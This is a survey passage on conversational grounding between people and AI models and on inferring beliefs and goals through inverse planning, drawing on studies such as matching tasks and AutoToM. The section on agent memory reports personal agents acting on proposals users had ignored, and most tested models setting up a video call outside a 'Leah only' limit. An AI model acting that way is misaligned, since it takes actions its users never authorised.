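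On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In Clark and Brennan's example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the words. Barbara asks "have a car?", which shows that she has not yet understood him. She answers "no" only after Alan says "yeah", and her answer shows that she has now understood the question.

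Alan's "yeah" is also a presentation, so it too needs to be accepted. This need not start another endless series, because acceptance can take very little. Barbara accepts the "yeah" by going on to answer. An acknowledgement, a relevant next turn or continued attention is usually enough, and in face-to-face talk a nod or a glance often is too.

When the evidence shows a misunderstanding, the partners repair it, for example by saying "I meant the study." This often takes less effort than avoiding every misunderstanding in advance. According to the principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise their combined work, not just their own share. A speaker can offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, or give a long instruction in instalments and check that the listener has understood each one. The medium affects which approach takes less effort. Text chat lets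 people reread and edit messages, but it removes the "uh-huh" that a listener can say while the speaker is still talking.

### The matching task and conceptual pacts

Most later studies of grounding adapt an experiment from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*. As Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe it, a director had to get a matcher to arrange 12 tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, in a particular order. The two couldn't see each other's arrangements but could talk as much as they needed. They matched the same figures six times, in a different order each time.

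On the first trial, one director said that a figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs", then described its feet. Over the six trials, descriptions became shorter and took fewer turns to settle. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as joint work in which the director offers a noun phrase and the pair repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. After that, the director can use a simple phrase, and the matcher can accept it by letting the director move on.

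Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark later called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between partners to see an object in a certain way. Unlike an ordinary word meaning, a pact belongs to the pair who made it. Another pair might settle on a different name for the same figure, so a machine can't learn the name in advance from text. Partners tend to keep a pact even when a more efficient description becomes available.

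*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1989 experiment in which people who overheard every word of a matching task identified fewer figures than the matcher did, because they couldn't ask questions or object. When researchers gave transcripts of such conversations to vision-language models (language models that also accept images), the models did much worse than human overhearers and, unlike people, did not improve over repeated rounds.

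### People and a model in every combination of roles

Zeng and colleagues let a model take part. They replaced the tangrams with pictures of 12 baskets and had each pair match them four times by text chat, with the same director throughout. The matcher also saw a few extra baskets, so that the last matches would not be trivially easy. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. It received the earlier dialogue and a prompt that advised it, for example, to be concise and to confirm when necessary.

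The 89 pairs that finished covered all four combinations of human and AI roles. The table shows the average change from one round to the next, with an asterisk where the trend was statistically significant.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (points) | Words | Turns | Words in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | −36.6* |
| Human and AI | 22 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* |
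| AI and human | 17 | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3* |
| AI and AI | 18 | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

Human pairs began at 80% accuracy and finished above 90% while saying less and less. One pair considered several names for a basket before settling on "scary rodent" by the third round. Another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to anyone else.

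When the AI directed a human, accuracy began at 85% but fell 15 points a round, or about 45 points by the end. The AI's descriptions got shorter after the first round, but they used more and more new wording, so the matcher could rely less on what had worked before. In one dialogue, a human matcher questioned the AI about the band on a basket in each of the first two rounds and placed the basket correctly both times. In the third round, the AI described a different basket by mistake. In the fourth, it described one that the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher pointed this out, the AI said that this was correct.

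When a human director worked with an AI matcher, accuracy was the lowest of the four combinations in the first round and did not recover in later rounds. These pairs also used the most words and turns. One director called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes". The AI asked whether it had little feet, and the director began to mention feet in later rounds. By the fourth round the director had stopped mentioning the red eyes, but the AI included them in its confirmation. AI matchers tended to repeat a whole description and ask for confirmation, whereas human matchers said "done" or "got it".

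Accuracy also fell because, after the first round, the AI director sometimes lost track of the list and described the baskets in the wrong order. This was not a failure of grounding, since a director could make the same mistake with a partner who understood every word. Zeng and colleagues name this mistake and the changing descriptions as the two causes of the collapse with human matchers, but they don't report how much each contributed.

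### Does more reasoning change the result?

Zeng and colleagues also ran follow-up experiments with AI pairs only. They tried a simpler prompt, three levels of reasoning effort, and pairs made up of different models, but they ran each version only once or twice.

| AI pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
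| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Because accuracy did not rise steadily with reasoning on, Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning made no difference to grounding. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. More strikingly, accuracy no longer fell steadily. With so few runs this could be luck, but it suggests that much of the decline in the main experiment came from running the model without reasoning.

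The results for effort hold up better. The AI pairs in the follow-ups still talked at length and repeated their descriptions, and showed no sign of forming the conceptual pacts that save human pairs effort. The follow-ups weaken the case that AI pairs inevitably get worse with practice, but they don't show how well a person would do with a reasoning model as director, because Zeng and colleagues tested no new human pairs.

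Pairs of different models did badly. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% by the last round, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% in one arrangement of roles and 63% when they swapped.

### Good with their own kind

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that pairs of AIs (GPT-5 with low reasoning effort) could improve a great deal. One partner described a tangram, and the other could only choose a figure, not ask questions. Both then learned whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles after every turn. Each pair described 10 tangrams five times each.

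Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% accuracy, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. AI pairs improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at 54%, about the same as AI pairs, and reached only 70%.

The AI pairs started poorly and evidently learned something during the game. If being copies of the same model were enough for them to understand each other, they should have done well from the first turn. Feedback after every choice may have helped them, and so may the reasoning that Zeng and colleagues had switched off in their main experiment.

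People mostly described the figures by analogy, as in "the ice skater", while the AI pairs mostly listed shapes or combined shapes with analogies. So Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as those in human pairs. People thought this version was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary version, but accuracy in mixed pairs improved only somewhat. It stayed well below that of human pairs, and the partners also reused each other's words less.

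Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing things before they can build on each other's descriptions, which would make grounding a property of the pair rather than of either partner. GPT-5.2's poor results with Gemini and Claude fit this idea, though they come from very few games. A simpler cause may also contribute. Human directors, and AI directors with AI matchers, were more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed, but AI directors with human matchers showed no significant difference. The prompt for short analogies corrected this, but a gap in accuracy remained.

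AI descriptions are long for a more obvious reason. Speaking takes people time and effort, while a model has no built-in incentive to be brief. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes training models on examples of people shortening their references in natural conversation. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% in one test, but still adapted less than people do.

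### When the evidence is missing

The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues uses a joint puzzle to study how partners repair misunderstandings. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a worker how to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Forty people, each as either helper or worker, solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, a much older model. The same pieces recurred, so pairs had repeated chances to agree on names for them. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board.

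Mixed pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, as human pairs do in similar experiments, but accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. When the helper can't see the board, human pairs compensate by asking and correcting more. But mixed pairs without a shared view clarified and repaired less than pairs who had one, and their conversation consisted mostly of acceptances.

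Some exchanges in the logs may explain why people gave up trying. When the AI was helper, one worker asked "is that right?" The AI replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went straight on to the next piece. When the AI was worker, one helper had it place a striped piece and then rotate it by 90 degrees. This repair should have added to their common ground, but in the next puzzle the AI placed the piece unrotated and the helper had to make the same correction again.

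Some human helpers did adapt to the AI by using the codes it gave the pieces, such as "ID16", apparently to make sure that it understood them. This is a kind of pact, but the human partner did most of the adapting, like the director who began to mention the rabbit's feet.

### Expressing uncertainty about a referent

In the same puzzle, an AI worker often answered a vague instruction by repeating it. If the helper asks for "the pink piece" and the worker replies that it has placed the pink piece, the helper can't tell from the reply which pink piece it placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a different reply would help by showing 210 people recorded turns from the helper's point of view and asking whether they would accept each move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

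| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

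With the original message alone, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-aimed expressions of doubt helped further, enough that people judged moves about as well as those who could see the board.

The third row is an upper limit, however, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added doubt only to those. A deployed model would have to rely on its own uncertainty, as in the fourth row. Poelitz and colleagues measured this by asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added doubt when its answers were widely spread. This added doubt to some correct moves, and people's acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people did no better at telling correct moves from wrong ones than with the description alone.

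The model's uncertainty is a poor guide because it misses one common kind of mistake. When instructions became vaguer, the three models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) made more errors and also became less certain. When the researchers put similar-looking pieces on the board, errors rose sharply but certainty hardly changed. The models tended to settle on one of the look-alikes with nearly the same confidence as before. For now, a precise description of what it has done is the safer thing for a machine to offer, since it helps the partner even when the machine doesn't know that it is wrong. (People in this study judged recordings, so it doesn't show how they would have repaired the mistakes.)

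### How often do models start grounding in ordinary conversations?

Matching tasks are designed to make misunderstandings likely. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines everyday use instead. It uses logs of conversations with OpenAI models from WildChat and Bing Chat, and logs from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn by its role in grounding, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

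The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so on this measure the models did no worse than people in the same role, though the tasks in the three sets differ and Shaikh and colleagues warn against direct comparison.

Other differences are harder to explain by role. Users asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as often as human assistants did. AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. An overlong answer may substitute for a follow-up question by covering several things the user might have meant, but the user then has to sort through them.

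Users also corrected AI assistants more often than human ones, in 18% of turns compared with 3%. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns in a conversation signalled a problem. After one such turn, the chance that the user's next turn would also signal a problem was 30%. Early trouble is therefore a useful warning, though the first failure may not have caused the second, since a difficult request could produce both.

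Shaikh and colleagues used these patterns to build a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. A model had to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer, depending on what a second model predicted that the user would do next. The models tested, which are now old, behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer and on about 2% of the rest. The second figure is partly a matter of standards. One request that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would be happy with a general answer. (When a machine should ask is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

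### Remembering what was agreed

Common ground also has to last from one conversation to the next. Many AI agents now store facts about the user, such as preferences and plans. But knowing a person's preferences is different from knowing what that person has agreed to. For example, someone may dislike sales pitches but still not want an assistant to turn them all down without being asked to.

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (October 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether personal agents distinguish what they know about a user from what they and the user have established. In one of the 160 scenarios, the agent says it will accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the history, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months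 later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent should accept directly in the first version and check with the user in the second.

An agent scored on such a pair only if it got both versions right, so always acting or always asking scored nothing. The best combination of model and memory system succeeded on 23% of pairs. When given the complete conversation history, the models succeeded on only 3% to 14%. All four models were small and fast, so stronger models may do better.

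The errors had several sources. Some memory systems lost the user's response when they summarised the conversation. One recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", although the assistant had suggested this and the user had changed the subject. Another system stored the whole exchange but failed to retrieve it, because a short reply such as "perfect" has few words in common with a later request about invitations. With the complete history, most errors occurred even though the evidence was available. The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which recorded between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user.

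More memory can therefore make an agent more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. When Chen and colleagues added the content of past proposals to one system's memory, the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out rose from 26% to 53%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered the share to 29%.

Clark and Brennan's account helps explain why silence is easy to misread. A partner who carries on a conversation without objecting usually gives enough evidence of having understood. But understanding a proposal is different from agreeing to it, and a standing permission to act for someone requires stronger evidence than a passing remark does. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the test. In WildChat, users ignored 24% of assistants' proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, and the agents tested responded to both in much the same way.

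Chen and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the model and its memory unchanged. They add a separate record of each arrangement, which lists who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and the dialogue that supports the entry. Before any consequential action, the agent checks the record and, if necessary, the original conversation. With one memory system, the record raised the share of pairs on which Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded from 21% to 51%, and cut its unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%.

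Agents must also respect the limits of an agreement. In one scenario, a user agreed to use video for future calls, but "for calls with Leah only". All four models had the whole conversation available and correctly set up a video call with Leah. Three of them then set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without asking, and one of the three mentioned the restriction while doing so.

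## How can beliefs and intentions be inferred from behaviour?

Grounding depends on partners telling each other things, but people do many things without commenting on them. When the owner gets up at four, walks into the kitchen and heads for a cupboard, the robot has only these movements as evidence. To fetch the right drink, it has to infer what the owner wants, and perhaps also where the owner thinks the drinks are.

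Inverse planning is the best-developed method for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. It works by finding the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible. In ordinary planning, people choose actions based on their goals and beliefs, so someone who wants coffee and believes it is in the left cupboard goes left. An observer who sees that person go left can reason back from the action to the goal and belief. The pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model reasons similarly about a speaker's choice of words, but inverse planning applies to any action.

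### A model of someone making a choice

To reason backwards, the robot first needs a forward model of how the owner acts. Researchers usually choose a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the person acting can't see everything that matters. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines the process by eight components, which look like this in the kitchen:

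- S is the set of possible states: where the owner is standing and which cupboard holds which drink.
- A is the set of actions, such as stepping left, stepping right or opening a door.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- G is the set of goals, here coffee and tea.
- R(s, a, g) is the reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g.
- Ω is the set of things the owner might observe.
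- O(s) gives what the owner actually observes in state s.
- γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

The cupboard doors are closed, so the owner has to act on a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If the doors were glass, the owner's belief would match the state and the model could omit b.

The model also needs an assumption about how well people choose. Perfect rationality would be a poor one, because a single misstep would rule out the true goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common alternative, in which people usually but not always take the better option:

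P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β · C(a, b, g))

C is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching goal g after action a, given what the person believes. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the action with the lower C. When β is 0, they act at random, and when it is high, they almost always pick that action. In the kitchen, a step the wrong way adds two steps, since the owner has to undo it. If β is about 0.69, there is a 0.8 probability that the owner steps towards the place where they think the drink they want is. Doubling β raises this probability to 0.94.

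Bayes' rule then turns the model round:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) · P(b) · P(g)

P(g) and P(b) are how likely the robot thought each goal and each belief were before the owner moved. For a series of actions, the robot multiplies by one P(a | b, g) term per action and revises b whenever the owner sees something new.

### Coffee or tea?

Suppose the left cupboard holds coffee, the right one holds tea, and the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to want either. The owner takes one step left. If the robot is certain the owner knows where things are, it expects this step with probability 0.8 if the owner wants coffee and 0.2 if the owner wants tea. The probability that the owner wants coffee therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

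Now suppose the owner rearranged the cupboards last week, and the robot assigns a 10% probability to the owner having mixed up where the coffee and tea are. An owner who wants coffee then steps left with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and one who wants tea does so with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. After a step left, the probability that the owner wants coffee therefore rises only to 0.74. If correct and mistaken beliefs are equally likely, the owner is equally likely to step left for either drink, so the step gives the robot no information about which one the owner wants.

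| What the robot assumes about the owner's belief | Coffee after one step left | Coffee after two steps left | Probability that the second step is also left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely correct | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 10% chance of being the wrong way round | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Either belief equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The last column shows that the same behaviour can fit different mental states. After one step, all three assumptions lead to the same prediction about the next step but different conclusions about what the owner wants. A robot can ignore that difference if it only needs to keep out of the way, but not if it is meant to help with the kettle. Watching the owner take more steps to the left wouldn't remove the uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that the owner has a wrong belief, the probability that they want coffee never rises above 0.90.

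The robot still learns something in the bottom row. After one step, it assigns a probability of 0.40 to the owner wanting coffee and knowing where it is, 0.40 to the owner wanting tea and being mistaken, and 0.10 to each of the other two combinations. One of the first two is probably true, so evidence about either the desire or the belief is now also evidence about the other.

A new situation can supply that evidence. If the owner opens the left cupboard, sees the coffee and turns back towards the right, the probability of tea rises to 0.80, and the probability that the owner started out mistaken rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Speech can provide evidence sooner. If the owner mutters "tea" while stepping left, the probability of a mistaken belief becomes 0.80, and the robot can point out the right cupboard before the owner reaches the wrong one. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2021), in *Quantitative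 mental state attributions in language understanding*, found that people's inferences from simple referring expressions are as fine-grained as their inferences from physical actions.

### Preferences or irrationality?

So far the robot has assumed that the owner is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person with a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every state.

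For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The owner who walks left may want coffee and be good at getting it, or want tea and be reliably bad at getting it. Even an observer who knew exactly what the owner would do in every possible state could not tell which from behaviour alone, so this problem is deeper than the uncertainty about cupboards.

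One might hope to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation of a policy can be:

- The person wants nothing at all, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
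- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Describing each of these explanations takes little more than a copy of the policy itself. The sensible explanation is also about as complex as a version with every preference and every choice rule reversed, because the reversal adds only a few symbols. Yet the two imply opposite ways of helping the person.

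Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it describes people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has the precise definition of "sensible" needed to prove it. But the mirror-image explanation is enough to show that simplicity alone can't separate preferences from irrationality.

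People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Designers can use human psychology to build such assumptions into a machine, for instance that people seldom work steadily against their own interests. In the kitchen example, that assumption is enough to dismiss the explanation that the owner wants tea and is trying to avoid it.

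Good assumptions are then hard to choose. The rule with β above allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If the owner plans every day to sleep until four but sleeps until five, a robot that assumes slips are random will eventually conclude that the owner prefers to sleep until five. Researchers have built models that infer preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing the immediate future. These models do better when people have those biases, but researchers have to think of each bias first.

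Varied situations and speech help less here than they did with the cupboards. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person behaves in every state, so new situations add nothing. Speech is also behaviour, and "I'd like tea" is evidence of a desire for tea only on the very reasonable assumption that people mostly say what they mean. People's reports about their own values can also change even with the order of the questions. For a household robot, I think the theorem is less worrying than it sounds, since nobody would build one without assumptions about people. But it does mean that no amount of video of human behaviour can reveal what people want by itself.

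### Comparing the model with people

Psychologists developed inverse planning to explain how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) set out the framework and compared it with people's judgments about the goals of simple animated figures. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to jointly infer what someone wants, believes and can see.

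The 2017 experiments used a student crossing a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks. The trucks could park in different places, and buildings sometimes hid them from view. Suppose the student walks past the nearest truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a second truck and goes back to the first. The natural conclusion is that the student was hoping for a third truck that wasn't there that day. An observer who only associated people with the places they walk towards would miss this preference, because the student never went near the third truck.

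In another task, which Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published in 2016, an astronaut crosses different kinds of alien terrain, sometimes making a detour for a care package. People judge how hard each terrain is to walk on and how much the astronaut values each package.

The student and the astronaut in these experiments are fictional, so there are no correct answers about what they believe or want. Researchers score a model by how closely its ratings follow people's ratings. A high score shows that the model makes the inferences people make, which is useful in a social partner, but such a model would also make the same mistakes people make about each other.

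A more practical limitation of the classic models is that each was written by hand for a single kind of situation. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to a diagram of the forces on one object, which applies Newton's mechanics but isn't the theory itself. A model of the student also contains facts unrelated to minds, for example that people can't walk through walls.

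Chandra and colleagues propose to represent the general theory as a small programming language called memo, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Each memo program models one situation, and the words can be combined to describe any number of people thinking about each other. Removing the ability to represent false beliefs gives a weaker language, which they use to model the theory of mind of a three-year-old. Several laboratories already use memo, which makes models quicker to write and run, but something still has to observe the situation and decide what the program should contain.

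### Mental world models

A robot also has to keep its picture of the owner up to date, using what engineers call a mental world model. Liu and colleagues note that this model depends on the robot's model of the physical world, because people form their beliefs by perceiving physical things. If the robot knows that the cupboard door was closed when somebody moved the coffee, it can record separately where the coffee is and where the owner thinks it is.

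After each action, the robot updates its estimate of the owner's beliefs and goals, predicts what the owner will do next, and compares the prediction with what happens. In Liu and colleagues' version of the model, a person's memory changes with what they do and observe, and recalling something counts as an action. The model can therefore represent an owner who stops halfway across the kitchen, remembers the rearrangement and turns round.

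With two agents, the model can become recursive, since the owner may also be thinking about the robot. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual extension, in which one agent has beliefs about the other's beliefs and goals as well as about the physical state. Each further level ("the owner thinks that I think...") multiplies the possibilities the robot has to consider.

Liu and colleagues divide existing methods into two groups. Some prompt a language model to take another person's perspective and answer directly. Others build an explicit model and calculate with it. This takes more computing but lets a designer see which belief led to which conclusion. Much recent work combines the two.

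### Language models that propose, and a calculation that weighs

In these hybrids, a language model supplies what researchers used to write by hand, such as the possible goals and how likely each action would be under each goal. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is, given the observed actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), for example, uses a separate call to the language model for each hypothesis about a person's preferences, so that one hypothesis doesn't affect the model's reasoning about another.

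AutoToM, the system by Zhang and colleagues, also decides which mental states to include in its model. In one of its test stories, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM must infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It begins with a small model containing only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. This model gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes they are fresh, because the story leaves open whether she noticed the damage.

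AutoToM scores each model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for the number of mental states it contains. An even split between answers gets the lowest possible score for certainty, so AutoToM tries adding Kavya's goal and her action to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows a monkey has chewed, so the action shows that Kavya believes they are fresh. If adding mental states doesn't help, AutoToM looks further back in the story.

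AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 81% on five question-and-answer tests of theory of mind. GPT-4o alone averaged 63%, and a version with hand-specified models reached 83%. The gain over GPT-4o alone was largest, from 44% to 76%, on a test with long accounts of people's movements around a home. On short everyday stories like Kavya's, the score rose only from 82% to 87%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro alone scored 86%. Explicit inference seems most useful for tracking a long sequence of actions. All these language models are now old, and newer ones may benefit less from it.

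The accuracy of a calculation also depends on the probabilities that go into it. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests the forward model on which such a hybrid relies by asking GPT-4o to predict actions across systematically varied beliefs, desires and costs. It compares the answers with a rational model and with versions of that model that lack one part. It concludes that GPT-4o has no coherent theory of mind, which raises doubts about AutoToM because AutoToM gets its probabilities from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses and gave inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses were alike.

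*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. In its system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and pictures and writes a small program describing the situation and the agent. A separate planning engine then calculates how likely each action is and infers the agent's mental states. The table shows the correlation between each system's ratings and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

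| Task and judgment | LIRAS | LIRAS without the inference engine | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Maze, each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
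| Maze, keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Maze, key and door colours differ | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Maze, two players cooperate | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

In the second column of figures, Gemini had the same written description of the situation as the full system but had to draw the conclusions itself. On the first four rows, it did no better than with the raw pictures, so the full system's advantage came from the engine, at least with a small model. The much stronger o3, which nobody tested with the engine, matched people about as well as LIRAS in most of the mazes, where both came close to the level of agreement between two halves of the human participants.

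In one maze that o3 got wrong, a player walks up and then turns right, although the nearest blue keys are on the left. If each key opens only one door, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because a player after any other gem would have fetched the nearer keys. If keys are reusable, a single key on the right would open both doors on the way to gem A, so people think A and B are equally likely. LIRAS's judgments changed in the same way. The o3 model did the reverse, rating A and B about equally likely when each key opened only one door and choosing only B when keys were reusable.

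But LIRAS needs more help than a person does. Its instructions have to list every action the agent can take and include rules such as not walking through buildings. LIRAS also reads a picture one grid square at a time, which would not work in a real kitchen. Ying and colleagues had to check and regenerate programs until they ran.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, combined a language model with Bayesian inference on a physical robot. A person and a robot arm took turns building one structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side and couldn't see the other's picture. An exact solution was infeasible because the robot would have had to solve a separate planning problem for every picture the person might have. Instead, a small language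 model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what a person with each candidate picture would do and compared that with what the person had done. The result served as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The robot initially gave the correct picture a probability of 0.25, since there were four candidates, and this rose with each update. Pairs finished in an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 when the robot had the same planner and could talk but didn't estimate which picture the person had. Trust ratings were 84.9 with the estimate and 81.1 without it. With only five participants, all graduate students, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the method can run during a live task, though the robot updated its estimate only once every two turns.

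Such systems also need a lot of computation. AutoToM reduces this by discarding unlikely hypotheses early. Without this step, it used 53% more tokens (the units of text that language models process) for about the same accuracy. Even with it, AutoToM calls the language model several times for one question, and a robot that took that long over each step would be too slow to respond in time.

### Do people infer intentions or see them?

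All of this assumes that minds are hidden and that behaviour is evidence about them. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who developed interaction theory in the 2000s, denies that people usually understand each other this way. In his view, when someone scowls, we see the anger directly rather than inferring it from the shape of their face. He thinks we can also see many intentions in how people move and in what is going on around them.

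Interaction theorists oppose two older accounts. Theory theory holds that people explain each other's behaviour with an informal psychological theory, and simulation theory holds that they use their own minds as models of other people's. Wiltshire, Lobato and colleagues (2015), in *Prospects for direct social perception*, point out that both accounts assume an observer has to work out what someone else is thinking. Inverse planning also makes this assumption.

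Their main criticism of the evidence is that participants nearly always watch pictures or videos of somebody else. In the food-truck experiment, for example, participants could not interact with the student they watched. Wiltshire and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which different regions responded when a person in a video held an object out to the viewer than when the person merely handled it. They treat this result as tentative because being shown an object on a screen is hardly an interaction. Interaction theorists can also cite findings that people's movements differ measurably with their intentions. A practised observer may therefore be able to see whether someone is reaching for a cup to drink from it or to hand it over, and would then have less to infer.

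Those who think we understand others by inference can accept that understanding feels immediate. Inverse planning specifies which conclusion the evidence supports, and a fast, unconscious process could reach that conclusion without our noticing. Seeing an object's shape also feels immediate, although the brain has to recover it from a flat image on the retina. This reply is fair, but if the inference account fits any experience of understanding, that experience can't be evidence for it. The evidence has to come from cases where the inference and perception accounts make different predictions.

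In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues asked people whether one figure was trying to help or hinder another. A model that inferred these goals by inverse planning matched people's judgments better than a model that relied on visible cues. People can also infer the mental states of someone they cannot see. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* gives the examples of a chewed pencil, which suggests that someone was anxious, and an open door, which suggests that someone left in a hurry. Its model reconstructs what the absent person probably did, and it also fits people's judgments better than a model based on cues.

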